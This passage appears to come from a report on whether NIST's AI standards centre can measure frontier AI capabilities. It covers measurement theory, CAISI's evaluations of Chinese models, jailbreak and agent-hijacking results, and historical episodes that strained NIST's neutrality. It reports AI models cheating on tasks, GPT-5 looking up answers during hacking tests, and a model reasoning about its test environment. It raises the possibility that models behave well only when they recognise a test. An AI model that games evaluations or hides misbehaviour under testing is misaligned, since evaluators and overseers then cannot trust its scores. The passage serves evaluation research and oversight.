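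The definition has other gaps besides cheating. One of the measure's main authors listed several in a January note for METR (2026). The time horizon is 40 to 100 times shorter for tasks that involve using a computer through its screen than for software tasks. Top engineers would finish the tasks faster than the professionals METR hired, so using their times would shorten every horizon. Using the arithmetic instead of the geometric mean of the human times would raise the averages by about 25%. These choices matter less for the trend, because METR can apply the same rules to every model. The author defends the estimated rate of progress and warns against reading much into the figure for any one model.

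### Changing setups, models and tests

Elicitation is the easiest of the four problems for a metrologist, who is used to specifying conditions. Costa (2026), in *Frontier AI Forecasting Has a Measurement Problem*, would record the benchmark version and the date as well as the run settings. METR's experience suggests also recording the exact wording of the instructions, which METR believes can affect how often a model cheats.

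In safety testing, an evaluator often wants to know the most that a model could do with any prompt and any tools. Specifying the test conditions is not enough for this, because nobody can try every combination of prompt and tools. Her result is a lower bound, which rises whenever someone finds a better setup. The uncertainty interval around her score does not cover setups she never tried.

An evaluator can manage changes in a model by keeping a fixed copy. Like a calibration, an AI score could apply to one version of a model on one date. Keeping a copy is straightforward when the developer publishes the model's files. If the model runs only on the developer's servers, the evaluator has to trust the developer to say when it has changed.

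Tests change too, because developers train models on the questions or because models become too good for the tests. Evaluators then need to connect the new scale to the old one. Costa compared the results of seven models on two versions of METR's task suite. The resulting estimate implies that a doubling of time horizon on the old version becomes an increase by a factor of about 2.3 on the new one. If the new suite had lengthened every time horizon by the same factor, a doubling would have remained a doubling. The estimate is rough because it uses only seven models, and detecting a 10% departure from a constant factor would take around 31. Costa recommends running a common set of models, chosen to span the scale, on both versions. Metrology institutes do something similar when they compare a new standard with the one it replaces.

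The last of the four problems is harder. METR noticed that GPT-5.6 Sol showed "substantial situational awareness" and reasoned about the evaluation environment. METR says it might become more worried if future models misbehave much less in testing, because they may have learned to evade detection. It considers this impossible to check in an ordinary pre-deployment evaluation, since that would require deep access to the developer's internal systems.

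Physical measurements can also disturb the thing measured. JCGM's entry *2.3 measurand* says that the technician must then correct the result. For example, a voltmeter draws a small current from a battery, which slightly lowers the voltage. The technician can calculate the undisturbed voltage from the resistances of the battery and the meter. Nobody has an equivalent formula for a model that behaves well because it detects signs of a test.

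### Quantities that a procedure defines

Metrologists can reply that they already measure things without an independent definition. Take Rockwell hardness, a common test for metals. On the scale for hard steel, a machine presses a diamond cone into the metal with a small force, then a much larger one, and then returns to the small force. If the remaining increase in depth is h millimeters, the hardness is

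HRC = 100 − h / 0.002

so a dent of 0.08 mm gives a hardness of 60, about that of a good kitchen knife.

Low, Gettings and colleagues (1999) write in *Rockwell Hardness* that Rockwell hardness "is not a fundamental physical property of a material" and that no other method can measure it independently. A technician who used a different cone or force would be measuring something else. JCGM's entry *1.26 ordinal quantity* covers quantities like this, which people define by a conventional procedure and can put in order but cannot add or divide. Steel with a hardness of 60 is harder than steel with a hardness of 30, but calling it twice as hard makes no sense. JCGM's other examples include the octane number of gasoline and a patient's rating of abdominal pain from zero to five. A term that covers pain ratings is broad enough to cover many AI scores.

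Industry depends on these quantities. According to NIST's *Hardness Standardization*, hardness is the most common industrial test for accepting metals and metal products. NIST is responsible for the traceability of hardness measurements in the United States and sells reference materials for them. Much of the scientific work has gone into specifying the procedure precisely. In *Establishing a Worldwide Unified Rockwell Hardness Scale With Metrology Traceability*, Song, Low and colleagues describe how better measurements of the diamond's shape made it possible to create interchangeable standard cones for different countries' machines.

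Octane numbers show how regulators can accept more than one procedure. A laboratory burns the fuel in a standard engine and compares its tendency to ignite at the wrong moment with that of reference fuels. The test has two main versions, one harsher than the other, which give different numbers for the same fuel. European pumps display the result of the milder test and American pumps display the average of the two, so gasoline sold as 95 in Europe would be about 91 in the United States. Both numbers are correct, and the difference causes drivers little trouble because each market has settled on one.

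By this reasoning, METR's 11.3 hours is a legitimate result if it is reported with the task suite, the software, the instructions and the rule on cheating. Evaluators could agree to report these details without first agreeing on what capability is.

They might also learn more about the concept as they try to measure it, as physicists did with temperature. The philosopher Hasok Chang tells this history in *Inventing Temperature* (2004). Early instrument makers marked the freezing and boiling points of water on a thermometer and divided the space between them evenly. Mercury and alcohol thermometers then agreed at both ends but could differ by several degrees in the middle. Nobody could tell which was right, because checking would have required a thermometer they already trusted.

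In the 1840s the French physicist Victor Regnault got around this by asking only whether thermometers of the same type agreed with one another. Mercury thermometers made from different kinds of glass disagreed at high temperatures, while air thermometers agreed well, so he preferred air. Around the same time William Thomson, later Lord Kelvin, proposed a definition of temperature that was based on the theory of heat engines and did not depend on any particular substance. Later experiments showed that the readings of air thermometers came close to temperature as he defined it.

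Physicists could start measuring temperature before they had fully defined it. Crude thermometers helped them develop a better concept, which they then used to build better thermometers. Regnault's method also resembles an interlaboratory comparison, which AI evaluators could run today. But the process took well over a century, and the behavior of air and mercury stayed the same throughout. AI evaluators have much less time, and so far they have no theory they could use to define capability as Kelvin used the theory of heat engines to define temperature.

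### Does the number predict harm?

A score that every laboratory can reproduce may still have little connection with harm. A hardness number is useful mainly because engineers have learned how it relates to other properties. The industry's *Standard Test Methods for Rockwell Hardness of Metallic Materials* says only that hardness "may correlate" with tensile strength, resistance to wear and other characteristics. It also says that a test at one spot may not represent the whole part. The surface of a gear, for example, can be much harder than its core.

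AI evaluators know less about what their scores predict. According to *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (2026), some safety benchmarks rely on a chain of proxies for real harm, which their designers assume is valid without justifying it. For example, a high refusal rate on a benchmark of harmful requests means less harm only if the requests resemble those of real attackers, attackers cannot get around the refusals by rewording them, and they cannot get the same help elsewhere. Procedures and error bars do not test any of these assumptions. Keller and colleagues at CAISI list as an open question how well pre-deployment evaluations predict a model's risks after release.

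Evaluators can't directly check whether test scores predict the worst harms. Engineers can test steel until it breaks, but evaluators have no record of AI-assisted pandemics to compare with bioweapons test scores. The best available evidence concerns intermediate steps, such as whether a model helps people carry out harmless laboratory work of similar difficulty.

A lump of steel also doesn't adapt to the hardness test, whereas products with software sometimes do. Volkswagen sold diesel cars whose software recognized the official emissions test and reduced pollution while the test ran. The test was precise and reproducible, which made it easy to recognize. A fixed public test of a language model has the same weakness.

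An AI evaluator therefore has to describe her test exactly enough for other laboratories to repeat it, but keep it fair by preventing developers from preparing their models for it. She could publish the rules for writing tasks and keep the tasks secret, which would work reasonably well for math questions or small hacking exercises. This is harder for red-teaming, in which experts try to make a model misbehave by any means they can think of, because prescribing their methods precisely would defeat much of the purpose.

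### The psychometric alternative

Wallach and colleagues conclude that evaluating generative AI is "a social science measurement challenge". Social scientists have spent more than fifty years measuring things like ideology and democracy, which are also abstract and contested. *The Benchmark Trap* cites a 1955 paper in which Lee Cronbach and Paul Meehl wrote that a test needs construct validation whenever people interpret it as a measure of something they have not defined in terms of direct measurement. By that criterion, most AI benchmarks would need it.

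Construct validation does not produce a chain of calibrations. The evaluator instead gathers several kinds of evidence, which Wallach and colleagues call lenses. For a test of hacking ability, they would lead her to questions like these:

- Do the tasks cover the main things that attackers do? (content validity)
- Do models that score well also do well on other hacking tests? (convergent validity)
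- Does the score measure more than general programming skill? (discriminant validity)
- Does it predict success against realistic networks? (predictive validity)
- What happens when companies and governments act on the scores? (consequential validity)

A test can pass some of these checks and fail others, and it may be valid for one purpose but not for another.

Perrier (2025), in *Towards Measurement Theory for Artificial Intelligence*, would divide the work by layers. Metrology suits the physical layer, where engineers can measure voltage and energy use in standard units. Tendencies such as scheming are more like the traits psychologists infer from test answers. Perrier also warns that a single scale of capability may not exist. If one model is better at chemistry and another at programming, which one ranks higher overall depends on how much weight each subject gets.

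On this view, the evaluators would need psychometricians and experts on each type of harm as well as metrologists, and a way for outsiders to help choose definitions. Wallach and colleagues want policymakers, users and members of marginalized communities to be able to debate those definitions without having to understand the software first. A metrology institute can host that debate, but its skill with measurement gives it no special authority to decide which harms matter most, because that is a political question.

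None of this requires a different institution. Gruetzemacher, Kilian and colleagues (2024), in *Envisioning a Thriving Ecosystem for Testing & Evaluating Advanced AI*, a comment to NIST, describe four schools of AI testing: the metrology tradition of NIST and its French counterpart, the people who build benchmarks, the developers and auditors who look for dangerous capabilities, and the researchers who treat capabilities as underlying traits. They place the third school furthest from NIST's tradition, but they still asked NIST to bring the schools together and set up a task force on shared definitions.

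An early memo was more skeptical, arguing that NIST may be poorly suited to measuring complex characteristics of language models. It was responding to people who cited NIST's facial recognition tests as proof of its ability. Facial recognition has a right answer, because two photographs either show the same person or they don't, and the government already had millions of labeled photographs. There is no such answer for how persuasive a model is, and the government has no comparable advantage in text. The memo also criticized an old NIST handwriting collection, which used samples from Census Bureau employees for training and from high school students for testing. Researchers came to prefer a version remixed by the computer scientist Yann LeCun. The memo suggested that the government instead fund private and academic benchmarks, for example through prizes.

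The contrast with facial recognition is a good argument about persuasiveness but a weaker one about hacking, where a script can check whether the model found the password. The handwriting example is less convincing, because a questionable choice of samples many years ago is weak evidence of whether today's staff can test language models.

### From energy use to trustworthiness

Some AI properties are much closer to a usable measurand than others. The table ranks six of them, from closest to furthest.

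| Property | Possible measurand | Main obstacle |
|---|---|---|
| Energy or time that a model uses | Joules or seconds for a given task, on given hardware | Access to the hardware |
| Accuracy on a fixed set of questions | Share correct for one version of the model and one setup | Training on the questions |
| Skill at short software and hacking tasks | Success rate or time horizon, with a rule for cheating | Uncertain link to real attacks |
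| Help that a model gives to an attacker | Difference in success between people with and without the model | Safe stand-ins for the real task |
| Tendency to deceive or seek power | None that evaluators agree on | Models that recognize tests |
| Trustworthiness | None as a single quantity | Disagreement about what it includes |

Metrology institutes could start on the first three rows with existing methods if they report the hacking results as performance on stated tasks, not as a measure of danger. Time horizons belong in the third row only while they are short enough that METR has plenty of tasks of that length. A time horizon of 11 hours put GPT-5.6 Sol close to that limit, and one of 270 hours put it far beyond.

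The fourth property is well defined in principle, because an experiment can compare people who have the model with people who don't. But the result depends on who takes part and how much time they get, and experimenters usually can't use the dangerous version of the task.

Evaluators do not yet agree on how to define deception and power-seeking. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) names both as concepts that existing tests often fail to measure accurately. An institute could already standardize a test procedure for them and get the same number from every laboratory, but it would still need evidence that a model with a good score also behaves well in situations it does not identify as tests.

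"Trustworthiness" is better treated as several properties than as one. It can include accuracy, security, privacy and honesty, and a model may improve on one while getting worse on another. An institute could measure some of these separately, but to combine them into one score it would have to decide how much loss of privacy a given gain in accuracy makes up for.

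## How have NIST's own evaluations of AI turned out?

NIST had tested other people's software for decades before CAISI first evaluated a frontier model. Much of its reputation for testing AI comes from its best-known tests, which covered face recognition and text retrieval.

### Face recognition and text retrieval

To enter a face recognition test, a developer sends NIST a finished program. NIST runs it on its own computers with photographs the developer has never seen, then publishes the error rates under the developer's name. The program scores how similar two photographs are and reports a match if the score exceeds a threshold. Raising the threshold reduces false matches but misses more true ones, so a developer could make either error rate look good by letting the other get worse. NIST prevents this by setting every program's threshold to give the same rate of false matches, such as one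 in a million. It then compares how many true matches each program misses.

NIST's face recognition tests tracked real progress. In 2018 NIST reported that the best software failed to find the right person in a large collection of photographs 0.2% of the time, compared with 4% in 2014.

NIST has run a yearly text retrieval exercise since 1992. It gives research groups a large collection of documents and a set of new search topics, and each group returns a ranked list for every topic. NIST pools the documents near the top of the lists, and its assessors judge which ones are relevant. Nobody can train on the answers, because they don't exist until the groups have submitted their lists. Assessors often disagree about relevance, but when NIST's Ellen Voorhees swapped one assessor's judgments for another's in the late 1990s, the systems' ranking barely changed.

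A test can therefore rank systems reliably even when the thing it measures is loosely defined, which is encouraging for ranking language models. The older tasks were much easier in other ways. A face recognition program does one job and takes no instructions, so elicitation hardly matters. The job also stayed the same for years, so NIST could reuse its procedures. NIST held a copy of each program, so its photographs never left its computers, whereas an evaluator who tests a model on the developer's servers has to send the developer every question.

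### Four reports on Chinese models

Most of the evaluations CAISI has published since 2025 concern Chinese open-weight models, whose developers release the files for anyone to run. NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks* announced the first, which covered three DeepSeek models. Reports on Moonshot AI's Kimi K2 Thinking and on DeepSeek V4 Pro followed, and the fourth was CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026). In the table, the GPT models and the open-weight gpt-oss come from OpenAI, and Opus and Mythos come from Anthropic.

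| Model tested | Published | Compared with | Capability benchmarks | CAISI's conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek R1, R1-0528 and V3.1 | September 2025 | GPT-5, GPT-5 mini, gpt-oss, Opus 4 | 13, among 19 benchmarks in all | Behind US models in performance, cost and security |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | December 2025 | GPT-5, Opus 4, gpt-oss, three DeepSeek models | 8 | Best Chinese model at its release, modest gain on V3.1 |
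| DeepSeek V4 Pro | May 2026 | GPT-5.5, GPT-5.4 mini, Opus 4.6 | 9 | About 8 months behind the frontier |
| GLM-5.2 | July 2026 | Mythos Preview, Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5, DeepSeek V4 Pro | 9 | Similar to GPT-5.2, from December 2025 |

The most striking results in the first report concerned security. When CAISI used a common jailbreak, a prompt designed to get around a model's safeguards, DeepSeek's most secure model complied with 94% of overtly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the US models. That difference is larger than almost any plausible margin of error. CAISI also tried to divert AI agents from the user's task with malicious instructions. Agents based on the same DeepSeek model followed those instructions 12 times as often as agents based on US frontier models. NIST's announcement doesn't give the two rates, so "12 times" could mean 12% against 1% or 60% against 5%.

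CAISI published a full table of scores for Kimi K2 Thinking but no uncertainties. On Cybench, a set of 40 hacking tasks, Kimi scored 40%, the same as DeepSeek V3.1, while GPT-5 scored 73.5% and gpt-oss 49.5%. With only 40 tasks, each score has a standard uncertainty of up to 8 points as an estimate of general hacking ability. GPT-5's lead over Kimi is clear, but gpt-oss's lead over Kimi could easily be luck.

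CAISI also asked Kimi politically sensitive questions in four languages. Its answers agreed with about 26% of the Chinese Communist Party's talking points in Chinese and 7% in English. Testing only in English would have missed most of the censorship.

The DeepSeek V4 Pro evaluation describes its setup in more detail. CAISI (2026) ran the model on rented cloud servers with DeepSeek's recommended settings, and checked the installation by reproducing DeepSeek's own score on GPQA-Diamond, a set of difficult science questions. For tasks that need tools, it used a simple agent from Inspect, the UK AI Security Institute's testing software, in which the model repeatedly reasons, uses a tool and reads the result. CAISI gave every model the same budget, for example 1 million "weighted tokens" on the hacking tasks. This measure counts everything the model writes in full and gives much less weight to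 what it reads.

| Benchmark | GPT-5.5 | Opus 4.6 | DeepSeek V4 Pro | GPT-5.4 mini |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CTF-Archive-Diamond (hacking) | 71% | 46% | 32% | 32% |
| PortBench (rewriting programs in another language) | 78% | 60% | 44% | 41% |
| ARC-AGI-2 semi-private (abstract puzzles) | 79% | 63% | 46% | No result |
| SWE-bench Verified (fixing bugs in real software) | 81% | 79% | 74% | 73% |
| GPQA-Diamond (science) | 96% | 91% | 90% | 87% |
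| Overall score, with 95% interval | 1260 ± 28 | 999 ± 27 | 800 ± 28 | 749 ± 46 |

On the other four benchmarks, one in science and three in mathematics, DeepSeek V4 Pro actually beat Opus 4.6 by a few points.

To get the overall score, CAISI estimates an ability for each model and a difficulty for each task, much like the mixed model in NIST AI 800-3. On its scale, the chance p that a model with score s solves a task of difficulty d follows from

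log₁₀(p / (1 − p)) = (s − d) / 400

so a lead of 400 points multiplies the odds of success by ten. On a task that DeepSeek V4 Pro solves half the time, Opus 4.6 would succeed about 76% of the time and GPT-5.5 about 93%. CAISI gives equal weight to hacking, software, science, mathematics and abstract reasoning. By this measure DeepSeek V4 Pro was about as capable as GPT-5, which OpenAI had released eight months earlier.

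### Disputes over the scores

Outside researchers Lambert and Brand (2025) noticed a problem in the 2025 DeepSeek report. In *Latest open artifacts (#15)*, they found CAISI's scores close to DeepSeek's own on three question-and-answer benchmarks but "off by a wide margin" on SWE-bench Verified, where CAISI measured 54.8% for V3.1 and DeepSeek had claimed 66%.

A faulty installation would probably have lowered all the scores, so the agent setup is the more likely cause. CAISI more or less accepts this in a note in its 2026 reports. It says its scores on this benchmark tend to be lower than other evaluators', probably because of differences in the instructions, the agent software and the token budget.

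The setup also lowered the scores of American models. OpenAI had claimed about 75% for GPT-5, and CAISI measured 63%, a drop about as large as DeepSeek's. But Opus 4 scored only 6 points below Anthropic's figure of 72.5%, so it ranked ahead of GPT-5. Giving every model the same setup is fair in one sense, but it can change the ranking. It also makes the scores a poor measure of the most a model can do, which is often what a government wants to know.

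People also disagree about how far DeepSeek V4 Pro was behind. CAISI contrasted its own estimate of eight months with DeepSeek's data, on which the model looked about as good as US models from two months earlier. This comparison exaggerated the disagreement, because DeepSeek conceded a lag of three to six months in its technical paper, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *DeepSeek V4 Signals a New Phase in the U.S.-China AI Rivalry*.

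The choice of benchmarks may explain much of what remains. *How far behind are open models?*, an independent analysis of 17 benchmarks, estimated that open models trail closed ones by 4–6 months on public tests and 8–10 months on private ones. In CAISI's evaluation, DeepSeek V4 Pro falls far behind Opus 4.6 on only three benchmarks, and two of those are not public. The third is the hacking test, where CAISI ran only a subset of the tasks and estimated the rest of the score. It is the only benchmark in one of the five equally weighted subjects. CAISI did, however, commit to its list of benchmarks before it saw the results, so it could not have picked the ones that made DeepSeek look bad.

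Outsiders can't repeat private tests, a complaint Hartford made about the 2025 report in *The Demonization of DeepSeek*. NIST's face recognition photographs were secret too, and secrecy is the best protection against training on the test. But CAISI could describe its private tests more fully without revealing the questions. In May 2026 it promised an in-depth description of PortBench, but the GLM-5.2 report in July still had only a few lines about it.

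Hartford, who makes uncensored AI models, also called the report a "political hit piece". He was wrong to say that it compared DeepSeek with no other open models, since CAISI also tested gpt-oss. His complaint about the framing is stronger. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said in NIST's announcement that the report made clear "that American AI dominates". CAISI was more cautious in the report itself. MeriTalk's *CAISI Report Finds American AI Dominates, DeepSeek Lags* quotes CAISI's disclaimers that the report does not assert any model's superiority and that its measurements have known "methodological limitations".

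The later findings are less one-sided. In 2025 CAISI found that a US model cost 35% less than DeepSeek's best model for similar results. Axios' *AI standards institute sounds alarm over DeepSeek* (2025) identifies the US model as GPT-5 mini. In 2026 CAISI found that DeepSeek V4 Pro was cheaper than the closest US model on five of seven benchmarks.

### The evaluations that nobody outside can check

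CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations by May 2026, but NIST's June list of CAISI posts shows only a handful of them. Two are joint pre-deployment evaluations with the UK institute, from before CAISI took that name in 2025. *CAISI Letter* (Budd, 2026) cites press reports that CAISI had to stop publishing its findings, but CAISI published its GLM-5.2 report after those press reports appeared.

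The published reports cover the easier part of CAISI's work. Anyone can download DeepSeek V4 Pro and rerun the public benchmarks, so critics could challenge the SWE-bench scores. When CAISI tests an unreleased American model, outsiders have neither the model nor the results. They can't tell whether CAISI drew out the model's full capabilities, whether it missed a danger that appeared after release, or whether the developer fixed anything because of the test. CAISI may have good reasons for secrecy, since a full report could reveal trade secrets or methods of attack. But outsiders can't count its work on unreleased models for or against it when they judge its performance.

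### Borrowed tests and volunteers

NIST's AI Technology Evaluation, launched in July 2026, is closer to the old face recognition tests than CAISI's work is. NIST's Technology Test and Evaluation Division, which is separate from CAISI, runs it. *NIST Launches AI Technology Evaluation Program* (2026), a notice from the American National Standards Institute, describes how it works. People with unpublished data bring a task they care about, and developers volunteer their models. NIST tests the models on the data, scores them all by the same metrics and publishes the results. The data providers learn how leading models perform on their problem without running a test themselves.

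In the first three tasks, models that handle both images and text analyze images from quantum science, genomics and public safety. Voluntary participation may skew the results, because a developer who expects a poor score can decline to take part. Face recognition companies had a strong reason to participate, since government buyers read the results. The maker of a leading chatbot has a less obvious reason to want a genomics score from NIST.

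CAISI has gone further into dangerous subjects with the help of outside partners. NIST (2026) lists METR, the research organization RAND, the biosecurity group SecureBio and Carnegie Mellon University among those that give it access to private benchmarks and data. Another partner is Scale AI, which builds training data and tests for AI developers and governments. In October 2026 Scale released DualChem, the first benchmark from its research agreement with CAISI.

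DualChem has 600 chemistry questions, such as how to synthesize a protein, whose answers could serve good or bad purposes. According to FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership*, experts chose the questions and reviewers with PhD-level training checked them. Scale then tested roughly 30 frontier models. By its account, the models were generally about 50% accurate and the best reached about 67%. With 600 questions, sampling error alone puts a 95% interval of about ±4 points around a score of 67%.

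The models often rated the risk of a question differently from the experts, and they usually answered even when they identified a risk of misuse. Scale's researchers had expected them to refuse more often when the risk was high and the benefit low, but found no such pattern.

Scale's research lead said the aim was to measure how much a model helps a novice. Unlike a human uplift study, the scores don't measure this directly, and some correct answers may be of little use to someone who can't carry them out in a laboratory.

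The government chose chemistry and contributed its knowledge of the risks, while Scale contributed the ability to build good tests and reported the results. For a center as small as CAISI, this is a sensible way to cover more subjects. But Scale's head of policy told FedScoop that the company could repeat the exercise in any field the government cares about, which suggests that Scale has much of the skill. Scale also works for the industry that CAISI tests, and Meta, which develops frontier models, bought nearly half of the company in 2025. CAISI would need enough expertise of its own to notice if a contractor's test was weak or favored a customer.

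### A joint test with the UK institute

The UK AI Security Institute is the obvious body to compare CAISI with, and in July 2026 the two tested Moonshot's next model, Kimi K3, together. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) covers only hacking, partly because of how Moonshot hosted the model. The GLM-5.2 report is broader, with tests of mathematics, science, software, agent security and safeguards, and gives far more detail about methods.

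The joint assessment makes up for this with a more realistic test, a simulated corporate network that the UK institute had already used on earlier models. A full attack involves 32 steps across about 20 machines and would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. On average, Kimi K3 reached step 17, GLM-5.2 reached step 11 and the best US models reached step 28.5. Kimi K3 completed the attack in one of ten attempts, while the strongest models completed it in six and seven of ten. CAISI's own reports on Chinese models include no comparable test.

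One success in ten attempts is compatible with a true success rate of about 2% to 40%. The steps are also not equal units of work, as TechInformed's *Open-weight AI model Kimi K3 completes simulated network attack* points out, and the later ones take longer and need more specialized knowledge. Step numbers, like Rockwell hardness numbers, only rank results, so reaching step 28 is more progress than reaching step 14 but not twice as much. The institutes warn that the network has no active defenders and contains a deliberate path for the attack, and that the test does not penalize the model for setting off alarms.

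The assessment also shows why governments want independent tests. Clark (2026), in *Import AI 465*, writes that Kimi K3 matches or trails the leading US models on the usual benchmarks, and suspects that Moonshot tuned it for those tests. Clark co-founded Anthropic, a competitor, so his suspicion alone would carry limited weight. But on a benchmark of 41 flaws in the Chrome browser's software, Kimi K3 never ran code of its choice, the most serious outcome, while the strongest models did so on an average of 20.

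### Does CAISI follow NIST's advice?

CAISI does some parts of testing very well. In a post on cheating, it reported that its staff read the transcripts of their hacking tests and caught GPT-5 looking up solutions online three times. Those attempts would have counted as successes if the staff had looked only at the scores. CAISI's staff also built a system that searches for new ways to hijack a particular model. GLM-5.2 resisted all 31 of the public attacks that CAISI tried, but attacks tailored to it worked, and it gave way sooner than the US closed models did.

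The statistics are weaker, which is odd for a center inside NIST. In December 2025, CAISI published the Kimi K2 scores without error bars. In May 2026, CAISI gave an interval for each model's overall score but not for individual benchmarks, although NIST AI 800-3 had explained how to calculate them three months earlier. The later GLM-5.2 report put a "±" beside nearly every score.

The table containing those figures doesn't say what the "±" means. GLM-5.2 solved 39.3% of 285 hacking tasks, for which the simple formula gives

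u = √(0.393 × 0.607 / 285) ≈ 2.9 points

This matches CAISI's "39.3 ± 2.9", so the 2.9 is one standard error. CAISI labels the error bars in its charts correctly but leaves the label off the table, so readers may mistake the 2.9 for a 95% interval, a misreading that critics of AI developers have complained about.

The uncertainty for the browser benchmark may be too small for a different reason. Each of the 41 flaws offers up to 16 points, for achievements that run from crashing the program to taking control of it. CAISI reports that GLM-5.2 won 21.4 ± 0.9% of the points. Treating every point in three runs as an independent result gives almost exactly that uncertainty:

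u = √(0.214 × 0.786 / (41 × 16 × 3)) ≈ 0.9 points

The same assumption reproduces the figures for the other three models in the table. If CAISI calculated them this way, it made the error that NIST AI 800-3 warns about. A model that takes control of a program has usually already earned the easier points, so the points for one flaw are correlated. The uncertainty for browser hacking in general must be much larger than 0.9. In the joint assessment later that month, GLM-5.2 scored 24% on the same benchmark, nearly three of the stated standard errors above its earlier score.

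The test setup can change scores by more than any of these error bars. CAISI ran the mathematics tests with a prompt that Z.ai recommends, and found that scores were 5–10% lower without it. The stated standard errors for GLM-5.2 on those tests are between 0.8 and 1.4 points. CAISI deserves credit for reporting the effect, and using the developer's prompt is reasonable for measuring what the model can do, but the table alone doesn't show how much the scores depend on the prompt.

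CAISI's best work so far has come from security engineering and close reading of transcripts, skills that a government could develop in many kinds of agency. Its clearest lapses are in stating uncertainty, the skill people most often cite when recommending a metrology institute. NIST has the expertise to correct these lapses and has published much of the necessary advice, but CAISI's testers have been slow to apply it.

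## Can a metrology institute stay neutral?

If CAISI's error bars are no better than other evaluators', the case for keeping it in NIST depends more on NIST's reputation for neutrality.

That reputation has a reasonable basis. NIST doesn't regulate, so a company can show it a problem without risking a fine. It sells calibrations and reference materials, but no AI product that would lose sales if a rival scored well. Manufacturers who distrust one another have accepted its measurements for more than a century.

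Anthropic, whose models CAISI now tests, made an early case for NIST in *Strengthening U.S. AI Innovation Through an Ambitious Investment in NIST* (2023). It called NIST "uniquely positioned to lead" on measuring AI and asked Congress to expand NIST's AI staff. It pointed to NIST's face recognition tests and proposed a similar testbed for language models, voluntary and centrally run, where developers could catch risks before release. Most of its other proposals concerned methods, such as cataloguing existing evaluations and checking whether they are valid. Anthropic focused mainly on expertise and said little about what would happen if a test result upset someone powerful.

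McBride (2024), in *Regulating Artificial Intelligence Must Not Undermine NIST's Integrity*, credited NIST's success to its ability to keep politics away from science. He worried that if NIST had to evaluate particular AI systems, companies and campaigners would have an incentive to influence the results, and the resulting disputes could damage trust in the rest of its work. He saw early signs of this in a March 2024 news report, in which anonymous sources said NIST staff had threatened to resign over the appointment of Paul Christiano, a former OpenAI researcher, as the AI Safety Institute's head of AI safety. The staff reportedly objected to his links with effective altruism, a movement that has funded much of the research on catastrophic risks from AI. McBride still thought NIST was probably a good home for the institute.

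The face recognition tests count against part of his argument, since NIST has published named companies' error rates for years and kept its reputation. But a company that scored badly on those tests might lose some contracts. The stakes are higher for frontier models now that the government has imposed export controls on two of them, and the temptation to pressure the tester is greater too.

An institute can also be independent of companies but give way to politicians, or resist politicians but rely too much on a security agency. NIST has had a bad episode of each kind.

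### The AD-X2 affair

In the early 1950s Jess Ritchie, a businessman in Oakland, California, sold a powder called AD-X2 that he said would revive worn-out car batteries. It consisted mainly of Epsom salt and sodium sulfate. The National Bureau of Standards, as NIST was then called, had tested battery additives for decades without finding one that worked. It compared batteries treated with AD-X2 to untreated ones and found no benefit.

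Ritchie collected testimonials from customers and persuaded members of Congress to take up his case. In early 1953 the Post Office issued a fraud order that stopped him from doing business by mail. The new Commerce Secretary, Sinclair Weeks, had the order suspended and forced the bureau's director, Allen Astin, to resign. Weeks told a Senate committee that the bureau had not been objective enough because it ignored "the play of the marketplace." He seems to have taken continued sales as evidence that the powder worked.

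Hundreds of the bureau's staff reportedly threatened to resign, and scientific societies protested. In April, Weeks agreed to keep Astin on while a committee of the National Academy of Sciences examined the tests. In August he made the reinstatement permanent, and that autumn the committee found that the bureau's work was sound and the additive useless. Astin remained director until 1969. Ritchie also gained something, because the Post Office dropped its fraud order.

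No law prevented the president from removing Astin as the bureau's director, and none prevents him from removing NIST's director today. Astin kept his job because the result was public, anyone with some old batteries could check it, and a respected outside body did so. The threats to resign also helped, since the government could not easily have replaced several hundred physicists and chemists.

The pressure started when a company that couldn't change the bureau's result got politicians to act against the bureau. An institute that takes no money from companies is still exposed to pressure from those with allies in government.

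### The Dual_EC_DRBG affair

Encryption software needs random numbers to make keys. One kind of random number generator stretches a short secret into a long stream of numbers that nobody else should be able to predict. In 2006 NIST published a standard with four such generators. One of them, Dual_EC_DRBG, came from the National Security Agency (NSA), which protects the US government's communications and spies on those of other countries.

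The generator keeps a secret number s and uses two fixed points on a curve, P and Q, which the standard lists. Multiplying a point by a number gives another point on the curve, but working backward from the two points to the number is practically impossible. In simplified form, each step works like this:

output = most of the digits of s × Q

next secret = s × P

Now suppose that whoever chose the points knows a number d for which P = d × Q. She sees one output, tries the roughly 65,000 ways of filling in the missing digits, and so recovers the point s × Q. She multiplies it by d:

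d × (s × Q) = s × (d × Q) = s × P

This is the generator's next secret, so she can predict all of its later output and read messages that rely on it.

Nobody has proved that the NSA knew such a number. But emails that later became public show that a NIST cryptographer asked in 2004 where Q had come from. A colleague on the project replied that the NSA had blocked a more open way of choosing it, and that he was not allowed to discuss this publicly.

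Two Microsoft researchers, Dan Shumow and Niels Ferguson, described the possible back door at a conference in August 2007. NIST kept the generator in its standard and did not advise against using it until September 2013, after newspapers reported on the NSA's efforts to weaken encryption, based on documents leaked by former NSA contractor Edward Snowden. NIST withdrew the generator in April 2014.

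NIST's outside advisory committee then asked a panel of experts to review what had happened. The experts recommended that NIST hire more cryptographers and be prepared to reject the NSA's advice. The law requires NIST to consult the NSA on security standards, but NIST doesn't have to agree.

Publishing the design allowed outsiders to find the flaw, but this was not enough because nobody had to answer them. NIST later did better with its standards for encryption meant to withstand quantum computers. It held an international competition in which researchers spent years attacking one another's designs. In 2022, two Belgian researchers broke a candidate that had survived several rounds. Their attack took about an hour on a single processor core.

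NIST's CAISI now also works with the NSA. In October 2026, they and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) issued *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response*, which sets out ten voluntary practices for handling AI agents that get out of control during training or testing. The NSA knows a lot about hacking that NIST doesn't, and the practices are public, so anyone can read and criticize them.

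Outside researchers like Shumow and Ferguson, who noticed the flaw in Dual_EC_DRBG, could not check a secret test for similar flaws. As Budd noted, an executive order in June told the Treasury, the NSA and CISA to develop a classified process for testing models' hacking ability, and it lets the NSA's director decide when to share results with developers and researchers.

### The pressure on CAISI in 2026

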